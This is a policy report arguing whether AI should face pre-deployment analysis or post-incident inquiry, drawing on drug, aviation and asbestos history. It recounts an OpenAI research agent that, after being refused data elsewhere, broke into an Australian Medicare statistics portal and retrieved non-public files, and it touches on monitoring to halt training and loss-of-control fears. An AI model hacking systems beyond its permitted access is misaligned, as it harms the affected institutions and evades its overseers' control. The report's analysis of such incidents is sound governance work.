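# Investigating technology after disasters or testing it before release: the case for pre-deployment analysis of AI

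## Two ways to govern a new technology

Governments can deal with the dangers of a new technology after it has done harm or before anyone uses it. In the more familiar approach, a government appoints a committee to investigate after something goes wrong, and legislators or regulators turn the findings into rules. The alternative is to require an analysis before release, the result of which can delay or stop the release. New drugs and new types of airliner go through this analysis. Most software never has, and the question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) should.

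In this report, the "post-incident committee model", or "post-incident model", means investigating a technology after it has caused harm. "Pre-deployment analysis" means testing a system and assessing its likely effects before release, with results that can affect the release decision. A company that tests a model but would release it whatever the results has not done pre-deployment analysis in this sense. Both labels are descriptive, and the first is not an established term.

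Australia went through a rapid version of the post-incident model in 2026. In June an AI system belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, breached a web portal linked to the national healthcare system. The breach was not disclosed until September. On 12 October a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister its early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Parliament had set up the committee in August, before the disclosure, so the breach did not create the inquiry, but it gave the committee a strong argument for more checks before another harm occurred.

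Real systems nearly always mix the two approaches. American law requires a company to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, but Congress passed that law in 1938, the year after a liquid medicine containing a toxic antifreeze ingredient killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, recounts. Products that have passed their tests also still need watching. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that audits before deployment may not prevent every incident, partly because models can show unexpected abilities afterwards. The dispute is therefore about how much a developer must show before release and how much can be left to find out later.

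### The terms

Deployment means making a system available for real use. A company deploys a model when it releases a public chatbot, but also when it sells access to a few selected customers or uses the model on its own code. A rule that applies only at public sale does not cover this internal deployment, which *Certified Safe* lists among the ways a firm could evade an approval scheme.

An incident is an event in which a technology causes harm or comes close to causing it, such as the Australian breach or a near miss between two aircraft. An inquiry is an official investigation, by a committee, commission or judge, of what went wrong and what should change. Inquiries can question witnesses and make recommendations, but somebody else has to act on them. The Australian body, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, heard OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney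 on 6 October and then produced a letter. Pearlman (2026) covered the hearing in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. In 2024 *Certified Safe* gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example, but GPT-4 has long since stopped being one. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Unlike a chatbot, which can explain how a login page works, an agent can try to log in. OpenAI's system in the Australian case was an agent. Kwon testified that the company's remedy was extra monitoring that lets staff stop *training* if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. This suggests that the agent's model may still have been in training, in which case a check at the point of sale would have come too late. *Certified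 Safe* proposes that the regulator step in earlier, by requiring firms to get a permit before they train a very large model.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer releases open weights by publishing them for anyone to download. A carmaker can recall a car, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights from thousands of other people's computers. Analysis before release is therefore the developer's last chance to find a problem and withhold the weights.

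Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused, and courts enforce it after the harm. For example, a driver who knocks down a cyclist pays compensation, and the prospect of paying should make drivers careful. Approval regulation forbids a firm to sell a product until an authority has judged the evidence for it. *Certified Safe* adds that the evidence comes from experiments on the product itself, and gives the American aviation and drug regulators as its models. Liability leaves the decision to release a product with the firm, while approval regulation gives it to the authority. Many arrangements lie in between, such as a government that tests a model early but has no power to refuse it.

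### How the argument reached AI

The worry that people would understand their machines too late is much older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a lecture to a meeting of American scientists in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can only give back what its makers put into it, and so stays under their control. Checkers programs had already disproved this by becoming clearly better than the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

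Wiener granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but warned that they may understand it too late. A machine works faster than its operators think, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". An off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator lacks the information needed to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because the brain receives no signal of where the limbs are. In another of his examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want.

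This argument is about operating a machine, and applying it to governments takes a further step. Wiener went some of the way, since he thought the same difficulty arose wherever two controllers on very different time scales had to work together. An inquiry is a slow controller. The Australian committee's letter came about four months after the breach, which is fast for an inquiry. But the extension is weaker for harms like the bottle maker's bankruptcy, which ruins one owner but lets every other factory learn from the mistake. The post-incident model depends on harms of that sort. Wiener's warning is decisive only if the first failure leaves nobody able to learn from it, or if the machines have changed by the time anyone has.

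Wiener used the example of nuclear war to give both a reason to test in advance and a reason to distrust the tests. Nobody could use experience of real nuclear wars to prepare a machine to run one, he observed, because gaining enough experience "would probably see humanity already wiped out", and weapons would have changed in the meantime. The programmers would have to use war games. But if the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued more generally that trial and error cannot handle risks of this kind.

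Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, popularised the idea in 2017. In an interview written up by PRI, an American public radio organisation, he described a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He said people had stayed ahead so far by learning from mistakes. They invented the fire extinguisher after they had fire, and the seat belt and airbag after many car crashes. He called learning from mistakes "a terrible strategy" for nuclear weapons and superhuman AI, and wanted people to get these right the first time because they would probably have no second chance.

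Tegmark did not ask anyone to stop, which he thought impossible. The comparison includes fire and cars as cases where the post-incident model worked, and a faulty spam filter presumably belongs with them. It does not specify where the line falls between a technology whose accidents people can tolerate and one whose accidents they cannot. Getting something right the first time is also much harder than testing it first.

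By 2026 a bleaker version of this view had appeared inside the AI industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has told several audiences about a conversation with the head of a leading AI company, whom he does not name. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports the version he told at a summit in India early that year, in which the executive thought the outlook so grim that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 Soviet nuclear accident, would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Gardels's July 2026 essay, *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes a fuller account, in which the executive expects no effective intervention until such a disaster happens and fears that, without one, governments will stay out until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible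 catastrophe.

This is a second-hand account of one person's forecast, so it is weak evidence of what governments will do. People tend to quote the remark as an argument against waiting for a disaster, which is odd because the executive was counting on the post-incident model to work. Since no one can control the size of an accident, that plan depends on the chance that one will be large enough to make governments act but small enough to recover from.

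Russell does not share the executive's hope. At a conference in Singapore, he predicted that the public would respond to an AI Chernobyl by demanding that someone "shut it down", and that trillions of dollars of investment would go to waste. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn* reports that he wanted AI developers to have to prove their systems safe enough, as developers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power do.

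History supports the executive more than Russell's reply suggests. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. Chernobyl led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new capital rules for banks. But Wilkinson and colleagues add that crises have not reliably produced *good* governance, and that the response goes better where institutions and expertise already exist. They would therefore draft treaties now, so that they are ready when a crisis makes agreement possible.

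### Three separate claims

Wiener's delay, Tegmark's fire extinguisher and Russell's anecdote are easily combined into a single case for testing AI before release. That case contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that the post-incident model fails. It might fail because a harm builds up too slowly to prompt an inquiry, because nobody acts on the inquiry's recommendations, or because the damage is irreversible. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence. Many rules began with an inquiry, so showing that inquiries sometimes disappoint is not enough. The claim has to hold for the harms that AI is likely to cause, especially the worst ones.

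Analysis before release would not necessarily do better. A safety check can block something safe (a false alarm) or pass something dangerous (a missed hazard), and a poor check may often do both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Tests can already change what companies do. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies still released the models, and whether they were right to do so depends on how good the tests and safeguards were. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings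 Institution, who thinks testing before release is important, told the Singapore conference that "the evaluation basis is thin".

The remaining claim is that commercial pressure prevents proper analysis. Russell describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He says a chief executive who held back a model until the company knew how to control it would lose the investors and then the job, while rivals carried on. Gardels quotes Russell as saying that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Russell holds governments responsible, and in Fortune (2026) he calls their tolerance of the companies' gamble "a total dereliction of duty".

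If competitive pressure between firms is the obstacle, a rule that binds them all should remove it, and some firms might welcome the rule. The pressure has not ended safety work, since Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. What is missing may also have other causes. Wilkinson and colleagues put much of the blame for weak international rules on competition between the United States and China, which no domestic law would end. And if Tabassi is right about the state of the tests, even a company with no competitors would struggle to show that its model was safe.

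## How a disaster becomes a safety rule

Whether the post-incident model fails for AI depends partly on what it needs to work. The process has six steps: harm, public attention, an inquiry, recommendations, a law and enforcement. It can stop after any of the first five.

Harm attracts public attention only if people notice it and connect it with the technology. When a medicine kills people in a dozen states, each family sees one death, and nothing follows until a doctor or laboratory finds what the victims had in common. Attention leads to an inquiry if someone in authority is pressed to explain what happened. To recommend anything definite, investigators need evidence, such as wreckage, medicine bottles or computer logs, and the power to obtain it. For recommendations to become law, a majority of legislators must agree on a text before the public loses interest, which is much easier if somebody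 has already drafted one. The law changes what companies do only if an authority has the staff and legal powers to check on them.

Political scientists call a disaster that starts this process a focusing event, a sudden calamity that makes citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for a solution. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that some kinds of disaster change policy much more than others. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 left highly visible damage on the Alaskan coast, and public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over an oil-spill cleanup law. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear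 power. Attention therefore depends on how visible the damage is, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous the technology is.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely, as a tablet or powder, against streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as an antifreeze. According to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*, the product was 72 per cent diethylene glycol, 16 per cent water and 10 per cent sulfanilamide, with a little raspberry extract, sweetener and colouring.

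Diethylene glycol is a deadly poison. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history written for the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The law did not require toxicity tests. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt with adulterated and mislabelled products, so a firm that sold a poisonous medicine under an accurate label committed no offence. A few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger, and so would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported that the chemical could damage the kidneys.

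The first shipments went out in early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison and issued a warning through newspapers and radio. A doctor in New York told the FDA about the deaths on 14 October. Massengill had already sent telegrams recalling the product, but they did not mention that it could kill, so the FDA made the company send stronger ones.

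The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to finding the bottles. They went through thousands of sales slips and questioned Massengill's 200 salesmen, one of whom cooperated only after Texas authorities had jailed him. They and others who helped recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that the firm had made and distributed. Patients had drunk the missing medicine, and more than 100 died, many of them children with sore throats.

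The legal basis for this effort was thin. The FDA seized the product for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. As Ballentine points out, if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to make sure it was recovered, and many more people would probably have died. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* reports that misbranding was also the only charge against the company, which paid a $26,000 fine. Its owner expressed regret but denied responsibility.

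The FDA's own investigation took the place of a long committee inquiry, and its commissioner, Walter Campbell, recommended that Congress require medicines to be safe when used as directed. A reform bill introduced in January 1937 had passed the Senate in March, before anyone had thought of the elixir, but had then stalled. After the deaths, Congress added a section on new drugs. The House passed the bill on 1 June 1938, and President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed it on 25 June, eight and a half months after the reports from Tulsa. The law required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could go ahead if the FDA did not object within a set period, initially 60 days.

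Officials had been pressing to replace the 1906 Act since early in the decade, so the lawmaking was slower than it looks. The disaster determined when Congress acted and led to an important added clause, but most of the bill did not result from it.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next major change followed a disaster that took much longer to notice. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for nausea in pregnancy. The drug damaged the developing fetus, so the harm appeared only months after the mother took it. In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked it to a wave of children born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew it in West Germany that month. Thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according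 to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), a paper defending the regulation of AI.

The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. An American firm had applied to sell the drug in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. The firm withdrew its application in March 1962. By then it had distributed tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, which the law allowed. The FDA later traced 17 affected births.

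Here too, a bill already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over its prices, but had made little progress with legislation. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. President John F. Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments less than three months later, on 10 October. They required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, through what OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation* calls "adequate and well-controlled clinical studies". They also ended the rule that let a firm start selling a drug if the FDA did not respond.

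The main new rule in the 1962 amendments, a requirement to prove efficacy, was a poor fit for the disaster. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so this rule alone would not have kept it off the market. Other parts of the law were more relevant because they tightened control over experimental drugs. Kelsey had held the drug back under the 1938 safety requirement, so Eguiluz and colleagues give the 1962 law too much credit when they write that it ensured such a disaster would not happen again.

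Thalidomide had been on sale for four years when Lenz made his discovery, and the American law followed only 11 months later. Doctors took about five weeks to raise the alarm over the elixir. Legislators moved at a similar pace in both cases, so the number of victims depended mainly on how quickly someone recognised the cause.

### Air accidents

Air accident investigation is the best example of learning from disasters. On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They had left Los Angeles within minutes of each other. Both were outside the airspace where controllers kept traffic apart, so the pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated and concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time.

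Congress held hearings and provided more money for radar and controllers, but the larger problem was that civil and military authorities managed flights separately in the same airspace. That changed only after further collisions in April and May 1958, when military jets hit airliners over Nevada and Maryland and 61 people died in total. The Federal Aviation Act became law on 23 August 1958, nearly 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. It put one new agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in charge of the airspace and safety rules.

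The Act left the job of determining the causes of accidents with the Civil Aeronautics Board rather than giving it to the FAA. In 1967 the job passed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress made fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. Regulation and investigation are separate because the regulator may be part of the cause of an accident. An agency that both directs air traffic and investigates collisions would sometimes have to find itself at fault. The drawback is that the NTSB cannot make rules. It sends recommendations to the FAA, which must reply within 90 days but may refuse them.

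Rules also separate investigators' work from punishment. Under the international standard, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability, and American law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. Courts and prosecutors can still pursue a negligent airline, but they have to build their own case. This separation gives mechanics, pilots and manufacturers less reason to hide what they know.

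On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to their regulator. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though crimes and accidents do not qualify. The reports are useful because near misses are much more common than crashes and the people involved survive to explain what happened.

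Flying became far safer over the same decades. Eguiluz and colleagues put a North American passenger's risk of a fatal crash in 1959 at 1 in 25,000 per departure, and the recent risk in the United States and the European Union at 1 in 29 million. The risk fell more than a thousandfold, although starting from 1959 makes the improvement look larger because airlines were only just introducing jets. Worldwide figures are worse. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or roughly one in 5.8 million.

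Investigation is not the only reason flying became safer. Jet engines proved more reliable than piston engines, and radar and flight simulators improved. Some of the rules that Eguiluz and colleagues praise also apply before an aircraft carries any passengers, including guidance from the 1980s on how to assess the safety of its systems. But some improvements did come directly from investigation. Congress closed a gap in air traffic control after a collision exposed it, and reports of a near miss that would once have stayed inside one airline now reach all of them.

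### When learning from accidents works

Aviation meets four conditions that most technologies meet only in part. One is that accidents, or at least near misses, are frequent. A single crash may be a fluke, so investigators learn more when they can compare it with others. Politicians also seem to need more than one accident before they legislate, since the Grand Canyon collision alone did not produce the 1958 Act.

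Making safety rules after accidents is tolerable only because each accident is limited in size. Even a terrible plane crash kills a few hundred people and leaves the airlines, the investigators and the government in place to respond. If it takes three accidents to get a rule, society has to be able to withstand all three, so this approach fails when even one accident would be too many.

Investigators must also be able to trace the harm to its cause. They could find diethylene glycol in the bottle, and aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash. The harm from thalidomide was much harder to trace, and Lenz might have needed even longer if the drug had caused a common ailment instead of a rare and conspicuous deformity.

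Finally, some body must have the power to act on the finding. In 1937 the FDA could act only because of a badly chosen word on a label. A body that has the power may still not use it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found in the FAA's own data more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport. The warnings were frequent, the cause was traceable and the regulator was powerful, but the helicopter route stayed open until after the collision.

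It also helps that aircraft change slowly. An airliner model may fly for decades, so a rule written two years after a crash still applies to mostly the same aircraft.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Australia's response to the OpenAI breach shows this sequence beginning in AI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent broke into a web portal where the government agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's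 public models.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent training and evaluation runs. The company told no one in Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. The government had made the matter public by 24 September, when Coker (2026) reported it in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

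The harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no sign of access to patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" and the incident "completely unacceptable". An event with almost no visible damage should have had little effect, by Birkland's account of oil spills. This one probably had more because no such breach had happened in Australia before, it involved a health agency, and the company had taken so long to report it. The government was also already interested in AI legislation.

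The government responded quickly to the disclosure. By 25 September it was considering laws for 2027 that might make companies report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A parliamentary committee was already sitting, and the government also commissioned a rapid review by its own agencies, which produced 18 recommendations. On 10 November, less than seven weeks after the story broke, Albanese accepted all of them and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes mandatory standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment, manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents.

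The regulator could penalise companies that broke these rules or refused to let the AI Safety Institute independently check their models. The review also suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It was unclear whether the breach had broken any existing Australian law, a situation similar to Massengill's in 1937.

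So far the case supports the post-incident model. A limited harm with an identifiable cause led to a plan for legislation within five months, and the plan covers internal systems as well as products on sale. But the process depended heavily on OpenAI, whose agent had done the damage. The first news came from the company, as did the early assurance that no patient data had been touched, whereas in 1937 doctors could see their patients dying and report it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical when AI companies check their own work. It proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information review a developer after any serious incident, which would bring AI investigations somewhat closer to those in aviation.

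The last two steps have yet to happen. Parliament is not due to consider the legislation until 2027, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the model behind the agent. The government has kept the full review secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security, so developers elsewhere cannot learn from it as airlines learn from a published crash report. Enforcement will also need people who can test frontier models and investigate what they have done, and the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan.

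## Harms that appear too slowly to prompt an inquiry

OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal within about an hour, in one place, and left traces that the company could find later. Many harms are not single events like this. Asbestos dust can take 40 years to kill someone who breathed it, and lead from petrol lowered children's intelligence without giving any one child a recognisable illness. Harms like these do not become news on any particular day, so no minister has to explain them and nobody appoints a committee to investigate.

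Delay makes it hard to connect an illness with its cause, because victims may have changed jobs or retired by the time they fall ill. The connection is hardest to make when the harm resembles a common disease, unlike the rare birth defects thalidomide caused, because a rise in a common disease shows up only in statistics, and only if somebody has been collecting them.

Governments also have little incentive to look for slow harms. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards that authorities once thought harmless. Its preface points out that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are spread out and come later.

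The slow appearance of harm does not explain every delay. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers Minamata disease, mercury poisoning in people who ate fish from a Japanese bay. Officials identified the disease in 1956 and attributed it to waste from a chemical factory. The government put industrial growth first and did not concede that mercury was the cause until 1968, the year the company stopped using the process that produced the waste.

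### Asbestos in Britain

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. *Asbestos* (Gee and Greenberg, 2001), a chapter of the Agency's first volume, traces what the British authorities knew and did over the following century. Neither author was neutral, since Morris Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and David Gee had been a trade union safety adviser.

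Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found the particles sharp and jagged, like glass. Deane's account appeared in the annual report of the Chief Inspector of Factories, which circulated widely among politicians and officials. Nobody refuted it or acted on it. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, with the same result.

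In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people who had been working in one room when he started there, and that the others had all died at about 30. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases, but added he had heard that employers now took considerable trouble to stop workers inhaling the dust. The committee left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases without checking whether the nine deaths had happened. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

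Britain still missed the hazard, despite having an inquiry and a witness. Nine deaths spread over several years in one workroom had caused no scandal, so the committee was under no pressure to find out more. The government's Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. Insurers in the United States and Canada, who stood to lose money if the work was dangerous, needed less evidence to act, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

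In 1924 an inquest in Rochdale examined the death of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked with asbestos. Her doctor said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. After more reports in medical journals, the government commissioned a study from a medical inspector, E.R.A. Merewether, and a factory inspector, C.W. Price, who published their results in 1930. Of the 363 workers they examined, a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by the dust. Nobody employed for less than four years had it, but 66 per cent of those employed for 20 years or more did. The true figures were probably higher, because Merewether and Price examined only current workers and missed those who had left through ill health.

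The world's first rules to control asbestos dust came in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report, along with medical checks and compensation. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process. They did not cover people such as insulation workers, who used the products and were often at greater risk. The authorities brought just two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968.

Asbestos turned out to be more dangerous than the rules assumed. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale, despite the directors' attempts to suppress it. Those with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the lung cancer risk of the general population. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause it, and it appeared about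 40 years later on average.

The government did not appoint another inquiry until 1976, after television programmes in 1971 and 1975 had drawn attention to conditions at an asbestos plant in Yorkshire. The local MP had complained that inspectors had not enforced the 1931 rules, and the parliamentary ombudsman had strongly criticised the inspectors. The inquiry, known as the Simpson Committee, published its report in 1979. It recommended banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn, and the spraying of insulation, which had largely stopped. Its proposals to license removal contractors and lower the dust limit for white asbestos were more useful.

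The government did not carry out the recommendations until 1982, three years after the committee had finished its work. That year, a two-hour documentary told the story of Alice Jefferson, who had mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months at the same Yorkshire plant. Doll thought the programme unscientific and emotional, but it served as something like a focusing event for asbestos.

Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, when the mineral was killing about 3,000 people a year there. Those people had breathed the dust decades earlier, so the ban came too late for them. The Netherlands had imposed its ban in 1993. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965, soon after most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

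### The latency lacuna

Gee and Greenberg call a gap in the evidence that moves forward with time a "latency lacuna". Suppose a disease caused by factory dust takes 25 years to appear. A study of people who fall ill in 1955 measures the effect of the dust they inhaled around 1930. The factory's owners can reply, perhaps truthfully, that ventilation has improved since then. Researchers who want to know whether the dust of 1955 is safe must wait until 1980, by which time the factory will have changed again. If conditions keep changing faster than the disease develops, researchers never have data on the effects of current conditions.

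Murray gave an early version of the owners' reply in 1906, when he remarked on the trouble that employers were by then taking. A study of workers from the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory, presented at a conference in New York in 1964, suggested that the hazards to life there might have been "completely eliminated". Gee and Greenberg suspect that the latency lacuna misled the researchers too.

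The factories did become less dusty, so the people who said that conditions were safer than before were presumably right, but they could not show that conditions were safe enough. Julian Peto, another epidemiologist, told the Simpson Committee that one worker in ten would get asbestosis even under the dust limit adopted in 1969. When data cannot settle such a question, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. For most of the century, the side that thought the dust was dangerous had to do so.

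The workers who stayed healthy also made the danger harder to recognize. Deane warned in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who appear to thrive on it, because they are the survivors. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers were still citing the pensioners who came to the annual party as proof that the job was safe. Comparing death rates would correct this mistake, but Deane thought it was practically impossible for inspectors to get reliable figures for any single factory with the time and opportunity they had.

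The same gap in the evidence is a problem for testing before release, since no manufacturer could have run a 40-year trial before selling asbestos. Early analysis could only have given grounds for suspicion, as microscopic examination did in 1898 and experiments on rats did in 1911. That suspicion would have been enough to justify extracting the dust and keeping records of workers' health. A ban would have been harder to defend at the time, because asbestos also protected people from fire.

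### How often early warnings are wrong

Authorities that act on suspicion will sometimes restrict things that are safe, and critics of precaution expect this to happen often. The first *Late lessons* volume could not test their prediction, because all 14 of its cases were missed hazards. The Agency had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms, but judged none suitable.

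The second volume includes another attempt, Hansen and Tickner's review *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more on the scale they used) that the risk was not there. They checked each case against the findings of international scientific panels or, where no international review existed, those of national bodies or journal articles.

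Only four of the 88 cases met the definition. About a third involved real risks, such as damage to forests from acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Many of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, including the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

One of the four false alarms was the American response to swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak among soldiers, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population and committed $135 million to vaccine production. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the feared epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

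The 88 cases are complaints about over-regulation, drawn from an unknown number of precautionary decisions, so four out of 88 does not measure how often precaution goes wrong. The test is also hard to pass. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer in humans, and a product that regulators restrict early may never build up the record of use needed to show that it is safe. Of the four, only saccharin and food irradiation resemble the case that worries technology companies, in which an authority holds back a safe product.

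Other researchers have challenged how the review classified its cases. Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, Cox said it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and that criteria like these could explain why it found so few false alarms. The objection is serious because moving even half of the "real" risks into another category would change the impression the review gives.

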